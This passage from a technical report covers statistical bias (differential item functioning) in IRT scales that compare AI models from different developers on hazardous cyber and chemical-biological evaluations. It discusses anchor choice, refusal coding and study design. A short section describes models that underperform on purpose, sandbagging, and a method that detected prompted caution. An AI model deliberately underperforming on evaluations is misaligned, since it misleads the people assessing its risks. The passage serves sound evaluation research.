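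The reduction from 13 flags suggests that much of the apparent DIF came from combining different kinds of refusal in one score. The finer matching could also have hidden real differences between developers. For instance, if Anthropic's models were stricter on every cybercrime request, matching on cybercrime refusals would remove that difference. With 21 and 11 models, the absence of flags on chemical and biological requests is weak evidence of invariance. The flags concern which requests the models refuse, not which harmful tasks they could complete.

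### Why a direct test is missing

No published study appears to have tested for DIF between developers' models on hazardous tasks scored for skill. One obstacle is that evaluators often keep tasks private or publish only totals, because publishing a dangerous task can help attackers and lets developers train on it. CAISI's and UK AISI's reports give average scores by benchmark or difficulty level, which can show that two tests disagree but not which tasks are responsible. Outsiders could run a DIF test on an anonymous response matrix, but they would need to see the tasks to judge whether a flagged task is flawed or measures a real skill.

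Access alone would not solve the problem, because there are too few models. Jin and colleagues restrict sensitive prompts and responses but release their matrix of scores, which includes four Claude models, four GPT models and three DeepSeek models. Even if every Claude model answered a question correctly and every GPT model got it wrong, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for tests on 304 questions. A perfect split between the Claude and DeepSeek models would give the same p-value.

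ExploitBench's tasks and its transcripts for publicly available models are public, but most developers in the study have only one model. Other security benchmarks already use IRT without testing for family differences. *CWE-bench* (2026) reports a Rasch model fitted to 250 tasks with four attempts per agent, and the formula has no term for the developer. The strongest agent would usually fail an estimated 66 of those tasks. Tasks that almost no model solves provide few successes to compare between families.

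A test of hazardous knowledge is more feasible. WMDP's questions are public, and Ai2 included them in its analysis of 100 open-weight models. A DIF analysis of those data could show whether particular questions are harder for Qwen models than for equally knowledgeable Llama models. It could not show whether the same is true of closed frontier models or of tasks that require a working exploit.

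## What should evaluators do with tasks that behave differently?

An evaluator who finds that some tasks are harder for one model family can drop them, keep them in the test but not use them as anchors, or give them a separate difficulty for each family. The evaluator can also report several abilities instead of one, or show how the result changes with the choice of tasks. These treatments can lead to different conclusions about which developer's models are more capable.

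### Ten shared anchors

Suppose developers A and B have ten anchor tasks in common. Eight behave alike for both, and the other two are 1.5 logits harder for B's models than for equally able models from A. The average shift is

(8 × 0 + 2 × 1.5) / 10 = 0.3 logits,

so linking with all ten anchors places every B model 0.3 logits too low, or about 52 points on CAISI's scale. Without the two tasks, the error is zero. Using eight anchors instead of ten also makes the link less precise, but its standard error rises by only about 12%.

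The table compares one model from each developer. Both models solve the eight ordinary tasks half the time. A's model solves the other two tasks at the same rate, but B's model solves them only 18% of the time.

| Treatment of the two tasks | What it assumes | What it costs | B's model relative to A's, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use them as anchors | The ten shifts average zero | A biased link if they do not | −0.3 |
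| Drop them | They are flawed or unimportant | Whatever only they measure | 0 |
| Score them, but do not use them as anchors | They measure something that should count | The result depends on how many such tasks the test has | −0.26 |
| Give them separate difficulties | The other eight are invariant | They no longer help compare the developers | 0 |
| Report two abilities | The two tasks share a skill | Two tasks measure a skill poorly | 0 and −1.5 |
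| Report a range | The evaluator can list the reasonable choices | No single number | 0 to −0.6 |

In the third row, the link is correct but the two tasks still count toward the score. B's model is expected to solve 4.4 of the ten tasks and A's model 5, a difference of 0.26 logits.

### When the dropped tasks are the dangerous ones

Dropping the two tasks gives the right answer if they are harder for B's models for an irrelevant reason, such as an unusual answer format. But they might instead be the only tasks that require a model to turn a program crash into control of the computer. In that case, an attack that needs two such steps would succeed 25% of the time with A's model and 3% of the time with B's, if the steps are independent. An evaluator who dropped the tasks would report that the models are equally capable, even though A's model is more than seven times as likely to complete the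 attack.

Using all ten tasks as anchors would not fix this, because the resulting gap of 0.3 logits is too large for the eight ordinary tasks and far too small for the two that matter most.

*The trade-off between model fit, invariance, and validity* (2020) analyses the same choice for the science questions in PISA, an international school test, using data from Britain, France and Jordan. It considers keeping a question with DIF, deleting it, or splitting it into a separate question for each country. Any of the three can be valid, depending on whether the cause of the DIF is relevant to what the test is meant to measure.

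In *Some thoughts on analytical choices in the scaling model for test scores*, Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022) object more generally to letting statistical fit decide what a test measures. They oppose giving less weight to students whose answers fit the model badly, because the result might describe a different population of students. Dropping tasks that fit badly raises a similar problem, since the result describes only the remaining tasks.

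Some tasks behave differently because their answer keys are wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for questions that stronger models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones. A group of strong language models judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong answer key. Skywork-Reward V2 matched the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models, perhaps because its training data overlapped with the benchmarks. Such a question favours models that have learned the error, so an evaluator should correct or drop it.

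An evaluator who drops tasks can preserve the balance of topics with weights like Zheng and Yang's. Each remaining question counts n/k times, where n is the number of questions originally in its group and k is the number kept. If two of four cryptography tasks remain, each counts double. If the evaluator drops the only two exploit tasks, k is zero and no weighting can restore that topic. Zheng and Yang do not think their results justify removing questions with high DIF.

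### Separate difficulties for each family

Under partial invariance, each of the two exceptional tasks gets one difficulty for A's models and another for B's, while the other eight keep the same difficulty for both families and so put all the models on one scale. This uses more of the data than dropping the two tasks, which still help to rank B's models against each other. But they don't help to compare B's models with A's, because any difference between the families on these tasks is counted as a difference in difficulty. Partial invariance therefore hides the exploit gap, as dropping the tasks does, unless the evaluator also reports both difficulties for each task.

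Partial invariance works well when the analyst knows which items are free of DIF. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) simulated a survey with eight questions, four of which had DIF. Partial invariance recovered the true difference between groups better than a simple average in nearly all conditions, especially when the DIF was large. It also did better than a model that treated all eight questions as invariant. But the simulation supplied the correct anchors (the questions without DIF), which an evaluator of hacking tasks would have to find.

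When more than two model families are compared in pairs, each pair can differ on the exceptions of both families. Suppose there are five developers, and two of ten tasks are unusually hard for each developer's models, and these two tasks are different for every developer. Any pair of developers then differs on four tasks, although each has only two exceptions. *Accounting for Measurement Bias* (2025), which proposes a method for ranking countries on school tests, raises this problem for alignment, the method that looks for the simplest pattern of differences between groups. A common version of alignment requires most differences between pairs of groups to be zero, while the proposed method requires only that most of the groups' own shifts in task difficulty be zero.

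Bayesian approximate invariance doesn't require evaluators to choose exceptions, but it would not help in the ten-anchor example. The version Wallin and Huang describe assumes that shifts are normally distributed around zero, which penalises squared shifts. With plenty of data, the best link is therefore the plain average, and B's models are again estimated 0.3 logits too low. This approach suits many small, unrelated shifts better than a few large ones in the same direction.

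### Several abilities, or a range of results

Reporting two abilities is the most informative option if the two tasks share a skill that matters. In the example, the evaluator would report that the models are equal at ordinary hacking and that B is 1.5 logits worse at exploitation. But with one attempt per task, the standard error of that difference would be more than two logits. An evaluator who suspects a separate skill therefore needs to write more tasks that require it before drawing a conclusion.

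An evaluator who cannot tell which tasks are exceptional can get a useful range of results by repeating the linking with every possible set of five anchors. Of the 252 sets, 56 contain neither exceptional task and give no error, 140 contain one and give an error of 0.3 logits, and 56 contain both and give an error of 0.6 logits. The evaluator would not know which result was correct, but would see that the choice of anchors can move B's models by as much as 104 points.

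Wallin and Huang recommend reporting such disagreements instead of choosing the analysis that fits best. The anchor sets compared should also include some chosen by content, such as one that leaves out all the tasks from one source, because random sets rarely isolate a shared cause. Choosing different anchors from the ten would not reveal a disadvantage that affects all ten equally.

### Adding new tasks to an old scale

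Evaluators also have to replace tasks as they leak or become too easy. In April 2026, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, in *Growing Pains*, adapted a method from educational testing called fixed-parameter calibration, which adds new benchmarks without changing the existing scale. It has four steps:

1. The evaluator fits a multidimensional IRT model to the first benchmark, using results from a set of reference models.
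2. The evaluator groups questions with similar parameters and keeps the most representative question from each group as an anchor.
3. When a new benchmark arrives, the evaluator estimates its questions' parameters while holding those of the existing anchors fixed. The evaluator then chooses anchors from the new benchmark too.
4. A new AI model answers only the anchors. The evaluator estimates its abilities from them and predicts its accuracy on the full benchmarks.

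The usual alternative is to re-estimate everything whenever the evaluator adds a benchmark. That takes more work each time and changes scores the evaluator has already reported.

Habba and colleagues tested the method on 395 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, and on 428 models with MMLU's 57 subjects treated as separate benchmarks. With 100 anchors per benchmark, predicted accuracy was off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error stayed low as they added benchmarks. The table shows how well the predicted model rankings correlated with the full rankings.

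| Suite | Questions per benchmark | Fixed-parameter calibration | Random questions, plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 25 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| MMLU | 10 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| MMLU | 25 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| MMLU | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The method's advantage over randomly chosen questions is clearest when there are few questions, and on MMLU it disappears at 25 questions per subject. Its main benefit is a scale that stays fixed as the tests change. The method needed about 100 reference models to become reliable on the leaderboard, although 25 were enough on MMLU. CAISI's scale is based on 35 models.

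Fixed-parameter calibration requires invariance over time as well as between families, because each anchor must be as hard for next year's models as it was for equally able reference models. Suppose 20 of 100 equally informative anchors leak into one developer's training data and become 1.5 logits easier for its models. If each model gets a single ability score, those models' scores rise by about 0.3 logits. If the evaluator then calibrates a new benchmark on those models alone, the estimated difficulties of its questions will be about 0.3 logits too high, and the error will persist when those questions become fixed anchors. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* cautions that future models will need their own calibration and validation.

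### How much error each use tolerates

Whether an error of 0.3 logits matters depends on the conclusion an evaluator wants to draw. The table applies this error to CAISI's score of 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a hypothetical safety threshold of 850.

| Conclusion | Margin, in points | Effect of a 52-point error |
|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro is less capable than GPT-5.5 | 460 | None |
| V4 Pro is more capable than GPT-5.4 mini | 51 | Could reverse it |
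| V4 Pro is below the threshold | 50 | Could reverse it |
| V4 Pro is eight months behind | – | Changes the lag by about a month and a half |

A coarse ranking can withstand the most error because two models swap places only if the shift is larger than the gap between them. An evaluator who sorts models into broad tiers could accept an average shift of half a logit, except for models near the edge of a tier.

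How much error is tolerable near a threshold depends on how close the model is to it and how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If missing a dangerous model is much worse than a false alarm, the evaluator should compare the upper end of the range with the threshold. In the example, the upper end for V4 Pro is 852, which would trigger the safeguards. A threshold defined by a specific achievement, such as completing a particular simulated attack, does not require invariance across families, although the result still depends on whether the test brought out the model's full ability.

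A gap expressed in months is the most sensitive to error, since any shift changes the number. CAISI's results imply a rate of 33 points a month. At that rate, the average shift must be below 0.2 logits for an estimate to be accurate to within one month, even before accounting for sampling error.

*AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* raises a different objection to precise gaps. Benchmarks may stretch some parts of the capability range and compress others, so a difference in points has no fixed meaning unless the scores have natural units. Measuring the gap in months partly avoids this problem. If an evaluator finds the date when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score, stretching the scale doesn't change that date, because it moves both scores together. DIF can still change the date, because it can shift one model's score without shifting the other's.

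### Accepting approximate invariance, or waiting for a test by family

Exact invariance is unlikely for models with different training, so the dispute is over how much evidence an evaluator needs before publishing a common scale. The best argument for publishing one is successful prediction on unseen models. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated question parameters from 102 models, leaving out the six they planned to test and those models' relatives. They then used results on one benchmark to predict how versions of the six models saved during training would rank on another benchmark of similar skills. With ten questions per benchmark, the predicted ranks were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for an earlier method of choosing questions.

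This is better evidence than a random split of models, because relatives of the tested models could not influence the parameters. But Hofmann and colleagues studied models before post-training, so their results leave out one of the main differences between commercial families. They also predicted how models rank rather than how far apart they are.

In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt argues that invariance is valuable but not necessary for every comparison. Using surveys of trust from 39 European countries, Bratt found that simple country averages were practically indistinguishable from scores that allowed for approximate invariance. For an evaluator, similar agreement would suggest that the ranking does not depend on the method, though it would not rule out a bias that both methods share.

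The argument for waiting is that good average predictions can hide a consistent error for one developer. Suppose 5% of the models came from one developer. If predictions were off by 8 points for those models and by 2.2 points for the rest, the average error would be about 2.5 points, which is within the range Habba and colleagues report. Hazard assessments often concern such a small group, and its models may differ from the rest in language, data and post-training.

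Withholding the scale would not remove the problem, because readers would compare raw percentages instead, and those comparisons also depend on invariance. A common scale at least lets an evaluator calculate the effect of different assumptions.

The two positions are closer if the evidence required depends on how the results will be used. Good predictions on unseen families reasonably support a coarse ranking, particularly if the gaps are wide. They are not enough to support a lag stated to the nearest month, so an evaluator who reports one should also publish the prediction errors for each family and show how the lag changes with the choice of tasks.

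### What a two-developer study would need

A study of hazardous tasks would first need **item-level responses**, with a separate record for each model, task and attempt. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides a shared format for such records. It has fields for who ran the test and the settings they used, and optional files for individual answers and agents' tool use. For hazardous tasks, an institute could publish the scores under anonymous task codes and let approved researchers inspect the rest. The researchers should label the skills each task requires before they see any results.

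The second requirement is **common elicitation**, which means giving every model an equivalent opportunity to show what it can do. Batzner and colleagues cite MMLU scores of 63.7% and 48.8% reported for the same model, LLaMA 65B, using different testing software. The difference is about 0.6 logits, twice the linking error in the ten-anchor example. The study should therefore run both developers' models with the same scaffold, number of attempts and token budget.

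Identical settings can still suit one developer's models better, so a second set of runs should give each model the best prompt and scaffold the researchers can find within a fixed amount of effort. If this helps developer B's models more than developer A's, the standard setup probably put B's at a disadvantage.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) go further in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* and give every model the same benchmark-specific fine-tuning before testing. This compares models' potential rather than their current performance. The method requires access to fine-tuning, and for hazardous tasks it could mean teaching models the dangerous skill.

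**Evaluators should code refusals separately from failed attempts.** Answers blocked by a filter and runs ended by a connection error also need their own codes. Suppose a model refuses three of ten attempts and succeeds in four of the other seven. Its success rate is 40% if refusals count as failures and 57% if they are excluded. If the model would have succeeded every time it refused, the rate would be 70%. Evaluators should run the DIF analysis with each of the three figures, because if the model family a task favors depends on the figure used, the families may differ in willingness rather than skill on that task.

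Reluctance is harder to see when a model attempts the task but does not try its best. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* compared each model's results on 40 questions with its earlier results, and detected 84% of the runs in which a prompt had made a model more cautious throughout. Evaluators could also repeat some tasks in an obviously harmless setting to look for this kind of reluctance.

The number of **models per family** needed depends on the size of the shift and the number of tasks tested. Suppose researchers want to detect a shift of 1.5 logits, with five attempts per task and a standard deviation of one logit between equally able models from the same developer. By the rough formula for repeated attempts, they need about 13 models from each developer for an 80% chance of detecting the shift on one task chosen in advance. Testing all ten tasks with a Bonferroni correction raises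 this to about 22. If they decide in advance to test the two exploit tasks together, about seven may be enough, provided that the models' deviations on the two tasks are independent.

These numbers are for unrelated models with overlapping abilities. Successive releases from one developer are related, so the study would need more of them than the formula gives. Land and Bikel reduced a similar problem by choosing 114 models whose patterns of correct answers had pairwise correlations below 0.8. That rule could leave very few models from a single developer, which is a reason to test groups of tasks instead of single tasks.

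The last requirement is a check on **held-out families**. Researchers would estimate the tasks' parameters without developer B's models, estimate each B model's ability from half of the tasks, and predict its results on the other half. In the ten-anchor example, if both exceptional tasks are in the second half, researchers would predict that a typical B model solves 2.5 of those five tasks, but it would solve only about 1.9. With one attempt per task, they would need roughly 20 models to distinguish this shortfall from chance. Repeating the check with a third developer's models would show whether the scale also works for a family that had no part in the study.

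The same check should cover how researchers chose the tasks. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, selected grammar questions that had tricked a panel of models from five companies, then rebuilt the question set leaving out each company's panel model in turn. When their own company's panel model was left out, Meta's models gained 0.12 relative to other models, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and DeepSeek's and xAI's each gained 0.07. For Meta and DeepSeek, the gain remained when the panel model was also excluded from the score comparison, so questions chosen to defeat one model were also harder for its relatives. A hacking test that keeps only the tasks developer A's best model fails would be biased against A's other models in the same way.
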